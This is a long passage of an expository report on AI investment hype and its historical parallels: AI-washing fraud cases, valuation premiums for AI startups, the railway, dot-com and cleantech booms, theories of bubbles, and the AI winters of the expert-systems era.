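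Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern at listed Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company by combining a count of AI terms in its financial reports with an AI model's rating of how much the company exaggerated in presentations to investors. High scores did not predict more real investment in AI. Shares in high-scoring companies did unusually well for three to six months and unusually badly over the following six.

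Some investors distinguish AI claims from actual AI work. In Li's data, funds that specialise in AI favoured companies with AI staff and gave almost no weight to claims alone. Wen and Guo found that long-term Chinese institutions sold shares in companies whose claims exceeded their investment, partly after visiting them. Venture investors can also visit a company and question its engineers, so they may be less easily misled by the AI label than stock market investors.

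### The price premium for AI companies

Step-ups were 2.2 for AI companies and 1.6 for other startups in 2026, a wider gap than in 2025, when they were 1.9 and 1.5. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives median pre-money valuations at each stage for the first quarter of 2026. The premium in the last column is calculated from those medians.

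| Round | AI companies | Other companies | AI premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $18.7M | $18.0M | 4% |
| Series A | $78.0M | $42.4M | 84% |
| Series B | $270.8M | $174.0M | 56% |
| Series C | $606.5M | $507.3M | 20% |
| Series D and later | $4,700M | $1,285M | 266% |

The price premium for AI startups is smallest at the seed stage. If the label alone drove prices, the premium should probably be largest there, because investors have little else to go on. The median AI seed round was $4.3 million, compared with $3 million for all seed rounds, so the label may bring in more money at that stage without raising the price. But AI startups may also ask for more because computing is expensive.

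The late-stage premium depends on very few companies. Stanford and colleagues warn that a handful of deals, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, made up most of the AI activity at Series D and later. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) put AI valuations at that stage at about three times those of other companies. The ratio was 3.7 in the first quarter of 2026, and PitchBook's next quarterly report put it at 6.6.

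Between those two reports, the median valuation of AI companies fell from $4.7 billion to $3.95 billion, according to Dina. With a ratio of 6.6, the median for other companies would be about $600 million, less than half the first-quarter figure. A median based on so few deals can change a lot with the mix of companies. Garfinkle (2026), in *87.5% of venture dollars went to AI. The rest fought over scraps*, describes the 6.6 as a step-up, which would mean that a typical late-stage AI company had become 6.6 times as valuable since its previous round. Dina reads it as a comparison between AI companies and others, which fits the first-quarter figures much better.

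Even a large and stable premium would not prove that the label raises prices, because AI companies may grow faster. Suppose two startups have the same revenue today, but one grows by 40% a year and the other by 58%. After five years the faster one has about 84% more revenue, enough to justify the whole Series A premium if investors pay the same for each dollar of future sales. To justify a premium of 6.6 times, the faster startup would have to grow by about 104% a year. Some AI companies have grown much faster than that, though investors cannot know which ones will keep doing so.

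Companies can also get the AI label after they have already succeeded. If a thriving software company adds an AI product and data compilers move it into the AI group, the group's median valuation rises even though the label did not help the company raise any money.

### False claims about AI

Fraud cases involving *AI washing*, or claiming that a company uses more AI than it really does, show what some founders thought investors would pay for. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the former head of the shopping startup Nate, with defrauding investors (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026) quotes his pitch that the app was "fully automated based on AI" and could complete purchases without people.

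Nate raised about $40 million. Prosecutors say its app's real automation rate was effectively zero, and that the app relied on bots and hundreds of workers. The Information reported in 2022, well before the charges, on Nate's use of human workers. Saniger, the former CEO, pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

In June 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment startup Joonko, accusing her of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. Joonko claimed to use AI to find job candidates. The SEC's enforcement director called the case "old-school fraud using new-school buzzwords", according to Risk Management Magazine. The description fits because Raz allegedly also lied about Joonko's customers and revenue. The alleged scheme ended after an investor became suspicious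 and confronted her.

The SEC had brought its first AI washing cases three months earlier, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia claimed that its machine-learning model used client data to predict market trends. The SEC found this claim baseless, according to Creole Studios, a software developer. SEC examiners had uncovered the problem in 2021. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. Delphia was seeking clients rather than venture money, so its case shows only that companies expected the AI label to help them sell their services.

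These cases do not establish Nisli's claim, made on a Berkeley law journal's blog, that the AI label is a "pricing mechanism" and that a startup's valuation rises the more it exaggerates. Prosecutors must show that a lie would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not how much less investors would have paid without it. Nate's alleged lie also concerned the company's future profits, not just the AI label, because an app that needs a worker for every purchase costs far more to run than an automated one.

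Investors sometimes have reasons not to examine AI claims closely. Fortune (2026) describes private equity firms that compete for few deals and need to invest their limited partners' money, which tempts them to accept ambitious claims about technology. They may have little time to examine a model, and few of them have the expertise. Startups that exploit this take a legal risk. *AI Washing* (2026), a review by the law firm Debevoise, says that overstating AI to investors can be grounds for a legal claim even if a company's shares are not publicly traded.

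### What each kind of study can show about cause

| Kind of study | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices around a name change | Prices jump when the label changes | Publicity, or new plans announced at the same time |
| Fund flows around a name change | Money follows the label without better performance | Advertising that accompanies the new name |
| Press coverage of matched companies | How much of a price gap coverage accounts for | Stories that spread outside the press |
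| One company's talk and hiring over time | Whether action follows words | Business news that affects talk, hiring and prices |
| AI startups against other startups | The size of a premium | Faster growth, higher costs, labels given after success |
| News text as a predictor | Whether stories change before prices do | Events that drive both |
| Fraud cases | That a false claim accompanied a sale of shares | Other lies, or investors who would have paid anyway |

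An experiment could separate the effect of the AI label from that of the business itself. Researchers would send investors descriptions of the same startup, identical except that a random half mentioned AI. Any difference in replies beyond chance would be due to the mention of AI. If 10% of investors replied to the plain version and 13% to the AI version, the study would need about 1,800 investors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, more replies might not lead to more investment, because the label could lose its effect once investors had met the founders and seen the product.

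## Railways, the internet and clean energy: earlier technology booms

The companies that gained from adding ".com" to their names were a small part of the internet boom. Relative to the economy, that boom was much smaller than Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. In both booms, investors were right that the technology would change the economy, but a great many still lost money. Venture funds financed a third boom, in clean energy, and got back less than half of what they invested.

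### Britain's railway mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. The country badly needed better transport. Even where the roads were good, coal could double in price a dozen miles from the mine. Investors rushed into railways in the mid-1830s and prices then collapsed, but many of the lines later did well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes that first boom as wildly speculative and also profitable for investors. By the 1840s people thought it had ended too soon, so real evidence supported the story behind the next, much larger boom.

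Almost all the money for the railways came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. A subscriber to a new line paid a 10% deposit and owed the rest in later instalments, known as calls. Someone who put £5 down on a £50 share doubled their money if its price rose by £5, but could still owe the remaining £45 if the price fell.

*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) identifies investors from the lists of subscribers that companies had to give Parliament. Merchants put up 30.7% of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and members of the armed forces 34.3%. Women and clergymen, the amateurs of popular legend, put up 1.2%, and working people about 0.1%. However, the list for the peak of the boom leaves out everybody who pledged less than £2,000, and subscribers could sell their shares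 before prices fell.

Parliament approved 91 miles of new railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. Share prices rose less sharply. The railway share index in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) starts at 1,000 in January 1843, peaks at 1,717 in August 1845 and ends 1850 at 734, when shares in other industries stood at 1,126. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at about £44 million, compared with a total government budget of about £50 million. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), railway spending that year was equivalent, as a share of the economy, to more than $1 trillion in the United States in 2010. Shareholders kept paying the instalments due on their shares as prices fell, because a line would earn nothing until it was finished.

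Several things reversed the boom. Potato blight and a poor grain harvest hurt the economy in the autumn of 1845, interest rates rose, and promoters sent Parliament about 800 new schemes by the end of November. A financial crisis followed in 1847. The new lines were also competing with the old ones. Receipts at the ten largest railways grew by 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their mileage grew by 110%, so each mile brought in almost a third less. In 1849 companies cut their dividends sharply, and the public learned that George Hudson, the "railway king", had paid dividends out of newly raised capital. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) recounts that he had also made companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices.

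Besides fraud, the boom suffered from overoptimistic estimates. Official estimates for the new lines promised profits of about 7% of capital, against 10% to 15% in the 1830s, and investors expected even more. A line planned to cost £1 million and earn £70,000 a year, with running costs at 40% of revenue, would need revenue of about £117,000 a year. By Odlyzko's account, construction typically cost about 50% more than planned, revenue came in 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of it. With revenue 35% lower, this line would earn about £38,000 a year on an outlay of £1.5 million, a return of 2.5%, when government bonds had been paying about 3% at the start of the boom.

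Odlyzko thinks investors should have foreseen this. Britain's railways took in £6 million in total in 1845, and the new projects made sense only if annual revenue reached about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. That would have been more than a tenth of the economy, and as much as the country paid in tax. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

Campbell judges the investors less harshly. He compared railway shares with those of 22 large companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks, and railways looked overpriced in 80 of them. The overpricing disappears once he accounts for how much each company's dividends grew over the following years. He concludes that investors could see a few years ahead but no further.

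These accounts conflict less than they seem to. By Odlyzko's reckoning, investors could not be certain of the failure until mid-1846, about a year after prices peaked, so his charge applies more to people who went on backing new lines than to people who bought at the top. Investors who can see only a few years ahead may also price railway shares sensibly against bank shares and still help to build far too many railways.

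Ordinary shareholders lost the most. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her £50 shares had once stood at £120 and had fallen to £20. Bondholders usually did well, as did the owners of small lines that bigger companies bought at the height of the boom. By 1852 Britain had built about 60% of the almost 12,000 miles that Parliament had approved since the first lines. Enthusiasts had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850. Britain did eventually reach 24,000 miles, but only in the early 1920s, about seventy years later than they had imagined.

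### The internet and telecoms boom

"Internet time" played the same part as "railway speed" in the 1840s. Everything was supposedly moving faster, so newcomers could displace established companies in a few years. Online shops had their own version, "get big fast", the idea that a shop should sell at a loss to attract customers and would make a profit once it was large enough. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, describe eToys, whose chief executive boasted of "losing money fast on purpose". Investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, or $86 a share, which was 35% more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, even though eToys had 1999 sales of $30 million, an amount Toys "R" Us could take in a day.

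Telecoms companies had a story about how fast internet traffic was growing. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said in talks that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would grow more than twelvefold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three, so anyone who believed the claim had little reason to worry about laying too much cable.

Venture investment in internet companies exceeded $100 billion, according to *Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025), and much of it came from inexperienced venture capitalists. Those with less than five years' experience made 10% of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000. The public joined in through the stock market, often with borrowed money. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely to borrow for their trades as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch.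 Telecoms companies also borrowed heavily. They spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States, and mobile operators in Europe paid governments about €100 billion for the right to use 3G radio frequencies.

The Nasdaq index closed at 1,005 on the day the browser company Netscape listed its shares in August 1995, peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and was back to 1,185 by September 2002. An index of 400 internet companies moved much further, rising tenfold from the end of 1997 and then losing 80% in nine months. Railway share prices in the 1840s had at least followed the next few years' dividends. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) cites research in which earnings and assets explained little of internet companies' share prices until after the crash.

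Goldfarb thinks the turning point was the results of the 1999 Christmas season. In Maryland Today's interview *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, he said that delivering parcels to homes was harder and more expensive than the story suggested. A company that loses money on every sale needs investors who believe it will profit later, and eToys ran out of them. Its shares fell to $6.25 by November 2000 and to nine cents before it closed in March 2001. Toys "R" Us eventually failed too, beaten by Amazon and Walmart. eToys had correctly predicted that the old toy shops would struggle, but not which companies would benefit.

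The Nasdaq's fall wiped out $4.4 trillion of market value. According to Wu, about 300,000 technology workers lost their jobs in two years. Lenders also lost heavily, because the companies that went bankrupt included WorldCom, Global Crossing and 360networks. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* compares these companies to the failed railways.

The more than 80 million miles of fibre laid worldwide stayed in the ground and made internet access much cheaper. The 3G auctions left no comparable infrastructure, though European taxpayers got the money. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, adds that the boom had taught programming to dropouts from art school and the humanities. After the crash, they could rent offices and servers around San Francisco for very little and build things they thought useful.

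### Venture capital in clean energy

Clean energy attracted venture investors partly because of their success in computing, and they hoped to get rich while saving the planet. Few people expected governments to pay for a new energy system, and *Venture Capital and clean technology* (2018) describes the appeal of a revolution that would finance itself, with each success attracting more money and talent.

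Venture capitalists made first investments totaling $123 million in 16 clean energy companies in 2006, according to Clean Energy Trust. In 2008, their first investments totaled nearly $1 billion in more than 100 companies. Including later rounds, they invested over $25 billion between 2006 and 2011. Most of the companies were private, so these sums are a better guide to the boom than share prices.

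*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017) added up the results of hundreds of these investments and found that investors had got back less than half their money. They lost more than $12.5 billion, and most of the loss fell on the funds' limited partners. An earlier version of the research, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*, compared every clean energy, software and medical technology company that first raised venture money in those years. The financial crisis hit all three groups, so it cannot by itself explain why clean energy did worse.

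The power law of returns may be one reason. A fund depends on a rare huge winner, and a company can most easily become one if it can grow without much more capital. A company with a new kind of solar cell has to build factories first. Then it has to compete with the cheapest producer in the world, selling electricity or panels to customers who mostly care about price. It needs several large funding rounds along the way, and it may be unable to raise any one of them.

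Investors seem to have learned this quickly. Global Venturing (2010), citing a paper by Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda of Harvard Business School, reported that they were already moving from new ways of producing energy towards efficiency, software, storage and transport. After 2009, barely 25 new clean energy companies a year found venture backing. Because of the mistakes of 2008, later founders struggled to raise money even when their ideas were good. The boom left no infrastructure comparable to railway track or fibre-optic cable, and solar power spread in the following decade largely through big manufacturers and government support.

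### Why some inventions cause no bubble

A list of famous booms cannot show what causes them, because the same causes may have been present when no boom followed. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore started from a list of 58 major innovations introduced between 1850 and 1970 and asked which had set off speculation. Radio set off speculation, and the price of a share in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin saved the lives of diabetic children but did not lead to speculation.

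They found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- *Uncertainty* about how anybody will make money from the technology, and who. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether radio's profits would come from stations, sets or transmitters, so investors could find a reason to back all of them.
- *Pure plays*, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology, with shares that people can buy.
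- A *narrative* that gets many investors to believe the same thing at once. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 did this for aviation, and 127 aircraft and airline companies then listed their shares.
- *Novice investors*, who are less likely to realise how little anybody knows.

Their best illustration is electric street lighting. The inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879, and his system reached London soon afterwards. In Cleveland, a few rich local businessmen bought the shares and mostly kept them. London's stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so people could speculate with money they did not have. A bubble in electric companies formed in London in the spring of 1882, but not in Cleveland. The comparison is unusually good because the technology was the same in both places, though the cities differed in many other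 ways.

Applied to the three booms, the conditions fit unevenly:

| Condition | Railways | Internet | Clean energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | About traffic and costs, less about how to charge | High | High |
| Pure plays | Hundreds of lines | Hundreds of listed companies | Many, mostly private |
| Narrative | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Novices | Disputed | Many | Professionals, but many new to energy |

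The model's condition about novice investors is its weak point. Goldfarb named the railway mania among the episodes that fit the model well, but Campbell and Turner found that people with business experience supplied most of the capital. The conflict may depend on the definition of a novice. Goldfarb and Kirsch include experienced investors who enter a new field and overestimate its similarity to one they know. This definition closely fits the software investors who moved into solar cells, but it also makes the condition easier to meet, since almost everyone is new to a new technology.

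Goldfarb and Kirsch's argument is also partly circular. They call any sharp rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, and reserve "bubble" for cases in which investors were fooled. In practice, they identify bubbles by looking for an influx of novices and a recognisable narrative, so two of their four causes are also part of their definition. A fairer test is whether the conditions predict booms and busts of every kind. They tried the model on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and keyhole surgery, to see whether it worked outside the cases that had suggested it. They say the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, and discuss technologies that should have produced a bubble but never did.

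Bubbles may be the normal result of major innovations. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, looked for a rapid rise and fall in the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000. It found this pattern in about 73% of cases, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). Knowing that a bubble is likely does not help investors much with timing. Goldfarb said in 2019 that one was forming in machine learning, and anyone who stayed out of AI from then on would have missed the rise that followed ChatGPT.

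### Perez's sequence of speculation and use

The economist Carlota Perez placed such episodes in a larger pattern in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, beginning with mechanised factories and canals and ending with computers and telecommunications. Each starts with an *installation* period, when financiers pour money into the new technology, prices run far ahead of profits, and companies build much more than customers yet need. After a crash, governments rewrite the rules. In the *deployment* period that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy and investors earn their money from its use. PWL Capital, a wealth manager, describes a similar sequence, in which the main bubble comes about halfway through and those who buy into it earn low returns.

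Critics object that Perez drew the pattern from history she already knew. Five cases are very few, and choosing the starting dates in hindsight leaves a lot of room to fit the pattern. Even with her own dates, the crash comes about 18 years after the start of one revolution and about 30 years after another, a range too wide to be useful to an investor with a ten-year fund.

The three booms give Perez's theory mixed support. The internet fits well, and so do the railways if only the 1840s are counted. But Britain had three railway manias, and the one in the 1860s, which Odlyzko calls "a disaster for investors", came in what should have been, under the theory, the calm years of deployment. Clean energy had the speculation and the crash but is not on Perez's list of revolutions. She could answer that it was never a separate revolution, but investors in 2008 thought it was, and they could not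 have used the theory to find out. The same difficulty applies to AI. Under the theory, its great crash is still to come if AI begins a sixth revolution, but may already have happened in 2000 if AI belongs to the fifth.

### Whether bubbles are useful

William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that some bubbles are needed to finance entirely new networks. Nobody can calculate in advance what such a network will earn, so investors who require that calculation will not fund it. Speculators will, because they expect to sell their shares before the network has to pay for itself. They waste a great deal of money, but the network remains, and later companies use it cheaply for purposes its builders never imagined. Janeway does not extend this defense to booms in houses or gold, which leave little that makes an economy more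 productive, or to booms financed by bank loans, which can bring down the banks.

Harford gives another reason why ordinary investment may be too low. Successful inventors soon have imitators, and competition passes most of the gains to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If companies expect to keep so little, they will turn down many projects that would benefit everyone else. Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, suggests that manias may correct this chronic shortage of investment, and that societies prone to them may benefit even though individual investors lose.

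Suppose a boom spends $100 billion on innovations worth $300 billion to the world. At Nordhaus's average, the companies keep $11 billion, so their investors lose $89 billion and everybody else gains $289 billion. This is a strong argument if the $300 billion figure is right. If the innovations are worth only $30 billion, the world is $70 billion poorer. Nordhaus's percentage doesn't show which case applies.

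Historians doubt that speculators choose well. William Quinn told Harford that Britain still suffers from the inefficient network its railway mania produced, whereas much of Europe planned its lines centrally. The *Edinburgh Review* was already complaining in the 1830s that up to four companies were starting rival lines on the same route. People who buy because they fear missing out, or because they hope to sell to someone more excited, have no particular reason to pick the routes a country needs.

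The benefits of a boom should also be compared with what would have happened without it. Someone would probably have laid most of the fibre eventually, as demand grew. If investors build a $100 billion network five years before anybody needs it, and could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, building early costs them about $47 billion in lost returns. Five years of cheaper connections may well have been worth that. But defenders of bubbles tend to count the benefits of the whole internet, when only those five years should be set against the waste.

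A bust can also delay a technology, which does not fit the idea that bubbles speed up its progress. After the lighting bubble of 1882, gas companies helped push through a law that held back electric light, and London still lacked it in the 1890s, when New York and Paris had it. Clean energy companies had trouble raising venture money for years after 2009.

### Rails, fibre and chips

The argument that a bubble can be useful holds only if the infrastructure built during it lasts until demand arrives. Railway companies have to replace worn track, but their tunnels and embankments can serve for a century or more. With old fibre, an operator can send far more data through the same strands by changing the equipment at each end.

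AI chips are different because they can lose most of their value while they still work perfectly. The large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and uses $700 of electricity a year. Six years later, new chips do eight times as much work per dollar of purchase price and four times as much per unit of electricity. A company can now get the old chip's work done for $925 a year, made up of $750 for hardware ($3,750 spread over five years) and $175 for electricity. The old chip's owner can charge no more than that, which leaves $225 a year after paying for electricity. Someone who bought the chip for almost nothing in a bankruptcy sale would keep it running, but it would be a poor foundation for a new industry.

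These figures are invented, and the result depends on when the crash comes. If most of the chips are only a year old at that point, buyers get several years of very cheap computing. If chip progress slows, old chips keep their value longer. Even so, the chips in a data centre would stop being useful far sooner than Britain's railways, which could still be used even if investors built them seventy years too early.

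Wu replies that the chips are only part of what companies are building. Data centres also need buildings, power stations and grid connections, which last for decades. They push electricity companies to run their networks more flexibly, and an Oracle data centre in Arizona has shown that it can cut its consumption when demand peaks. A new owner can put new chips in an old building, much as telecoms companies put new equipment on old fibre. How much this is worth depends on what share of the money goes on chips, and on location. If a data centre closes, a power line built for it will still have other customers in a city but may have none at a remote site.

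Software and skills also last longer than chips, and they cost almost nothing to move. A method for training a model more cheaply still works after the company that invented it goes bankrupt, if somebody published it or remembers it. The programmers Doctorow describes took what they knew from failed companies to new ones. But the industry lost the skills of workers who lost their jobs and never came back.

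## Earlier booms and busts in artificial intelligence

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. Governments caused the early ones by cutting funding, since public agencies supplied most of the money until about 1980. There were no AI stocks at the time and few venture investors in the field. Venture capitalists first invested in AI on a large scale in the 1980s, when they funded programs called expert systems. When that boom ended, investors, customers and public agencies all pulled back within a few years of one another.

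### When governments withdrew

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the *perceptron*, a program that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by changing the weights after a mistake. The US Navy, which paid for the work, told the press that it expected later versions to walk, talk, write and be conscious of their own existence.

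In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book with proofs of what a simple perceptron cannot do. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, adds up the weights of those that are on, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. If it should answer yes only when exactly one input is on, each weight must be above the threshold. The threshold cannot be below zero, or the perceptron would answer yes with both inputs off. The sum of the two weights must then also be above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. Adding layers solves the problem, but nobody at the time had a good way to train multilayer networks. Most US funding for neural networks disappeared for over a decade, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

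In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. The project's leader suggested that practical machine translation might be three to five years away. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists that the US government had set up, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The government, which had spent about $20 million on machine translation, then cut the funding drastically.

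In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. His main technical objection was that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to examine over five steps and 10 billion over ten. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, the council cut its AI funding and British AI took ten years to recover. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, also reduced its support for AI in the late 1970s because the research had produced little of clear military use.

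A single report could do this much damage because one or two agencies funded nearly all the research. American researchers responded by looking for money from companies.

### What expert systems did

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as facts and if-then rules, and a separate part of the program, the *inference engine*, applies the rules to each case. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. If a patient had meningitis that might be bacterial, the stain showed no organisms, and the patient had serious burns, one rule identified a particular bacterium as a possible cause. MYCIN's recommendations were about as accurate as a doctor's. Programmers had to get such rules by questioning experts, who often could not explain how they reached their decisions.

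XCON, originally called R1, was the program that convinced businesses. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its computers to order, and a typical system had about 90 components, with many rules about which could go together. DEC's own attempts to write a conventional program to choose the components failed, according to Maxa Press. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built XCON, an expert system that could do it. DEC claimed that XCON saved it about $40 million a year, according to the University of Auckland, though other accounts give the figure as $25 million. DEC had a financial interest in expert systems, since it sold computers for AI work and in 1984 paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, an expert-systems company that McDermott had helped to found.

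Much of the boom rested on this one example. At the 1984 conference of AAAI, the US society for AI researchers, an audience member said he could not see any other expert systems that were working successfully and asked for examples. John McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much money they saved, according to the transcript published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

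Better evidence came later from American Express, which used an expert system to help decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months, and Phillips reports that the savings in staff time gave a return of 45% to 67% a year. The technology could be profitable when used for a narrow, repetitive decision. According to the recollections in Software Memories' *AI memories*, only a few expert systems ever had thousands of rules.

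### Who paid for the companies

Some of the new companies sold *shells*, expert systems with no knowledge in them, and customers were supposed to add their own. Others sold *Lisp machines*, computers designed to run Lisp, a programming language that most AI researchers preferred but that ran slowly on ordinary computers.

| Company | Founded | Product | Money raised | Sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
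| Symbolics | 1980 | Lisp machines | Over $70M by 1988 | Venture firms, 1984 listing |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 1980 | Lisp machines | $40M by late 1985 | Venture firms, Texas Instruments |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | Shell | $29M by 1986 | 1983 listing, later share sale |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | Shells | $17M by 1986 | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex |
| Inference | 1979 | Shell | $15M by 1986 | Lockheed, Ford |
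| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Shell | $11M by 1986 | DEC, Texas Instruments, Boeing |

Symbolics, which came out of MIT's AI laboratory, started with $250,000 from friends and family and later raised $1.5 million from East Coast venture capitalists. In 1984, the year it went public, it shipped machines that did not yet work so it could record the sales, and fixed them afterwards.

IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, which sold software for analysing DNA. That software had too few customers, so the founders took MYCIN's design, removed the medical knowledge and sold the shell. The company listed in December 1983, raising $9 million, and renamed itself IntelliCorp the following summer. In late 1985 it sold another $22.7 million of shares, although it had made no profit since 1980.

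Twenty Stanford researchers founded Teknowledge. General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of the company in 1984, valuing it at about $27 million. Its salespeople, some straight out of business school, demonstrated its first product to corporate buyers with a program that chose a wine to go with dinner. Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at $13 a share. Five months later the shares were trading at about 100 times annual earnings of 13 cents a share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office*.

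Large companies that bought shares in these startups usually also agreed to use their products. This was the reverse of circular financing in which a supplier invests in its customers. Teknowledge's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that such investors got "a window on this new technology". A company could get that from a single purchase, so early sales were weak evidence of lasting demand. In 1986, 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue came from custom work, much of it for its own shareholders.

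Forecasters expected the early growth to continue at least as fast. Sales of expert-systems software were $74 million in 1985, and the consulting firm DM Data expected them to reach $810 million in 1990, which required growth of 61% a year. INPUT (1985), a market research report, had a section headed "AI Market Exploding". Forecasts made in 1986 for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual sales were around $400 million, according to Phillips. She warns that even reputable magazines disagreed widely about the industry's size, but no plausible error would explain a difference that large.

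Some of the people advising investors had a financial stake in the deals. A former stock analyst writes in Software Memories (2015) that he "unfortunately earned investment banking fees" by steering people into money-losing investments in Teknowledge, Symbolics and a third AI company. William Janeway, then an investment banker, who later argued that bubbles can be useful, was among those who were wary from the start. At an MIT meeting in 1983, he said that the parts of AI worth financing might be those that had stopped being AI.

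### Japan's plan and the American reply

In 1981 Japan's government, companies and universities began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and the writer Pamela McCorduck turned it into a story of national danger in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Phillips thinks Feigenbaum meant to scare readers into action, and funding for AI research followed. Feigenbaum also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

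Britain answered with its Alvey programme. In the United States, DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Phillips says the initiative gave aerospace companies $700 million to become expert in AI. Those companies needed shells and Lisp machines, so part of the public money reached the startups as sales. She calls the result an artificial market. An investor who looked only at a startup's revenue could easily have mistaken government spending for commercial demand.

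The threat from Japan did not materialize. In 1992 the Fifth Generation project presented research prototypes instead of commercial products, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Second AI Winter*.

### The warning of 1984

A panel at the 1984 AAAI conference discussed whether the AI boom would end badly. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case five years ahead in which self-driving vehicles fail, Japan abandons its computing program, every startup goes under and researchers rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it was likely.

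Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He thought press coverage hardly mattered, but that big companies could do real harm. They were setting up AI groups staffed by people, many of whom had only read a book on the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials and research funding would suffer. Minsky was not on the panel, though popular histories often say that he and Schank gave this warning together.

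Two of the other speakers disagreed with him. John McDermott expected disappointed customers to become better informed and carry on. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among the makers of Lisp machines and expert systems, but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow.

### The collapse from 1987

The market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics had 58% of it. Lisp Machines Inc. had raised another $18.1 million by November 1985 but filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. By then almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and the price of a Symbolics machine had dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

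The underlying problem was cheaper general-purpose hardware. Suppose a Lisp machine runs AI programs four times as fast as an ordinary workstation of the same price, and workstations double in speed every 18 months. The Lisp machine loses its lead in three years unless its maker improves it just as quickly, with far fewer sales to fund the work. An engineer who helped found Symbolics told Phillips that the company's machines were still much more productive than those of Sun, a maker of general-purpose workstations. But the Symbolics machines cost twice as much, and buyers comparing specifications saw little difference.

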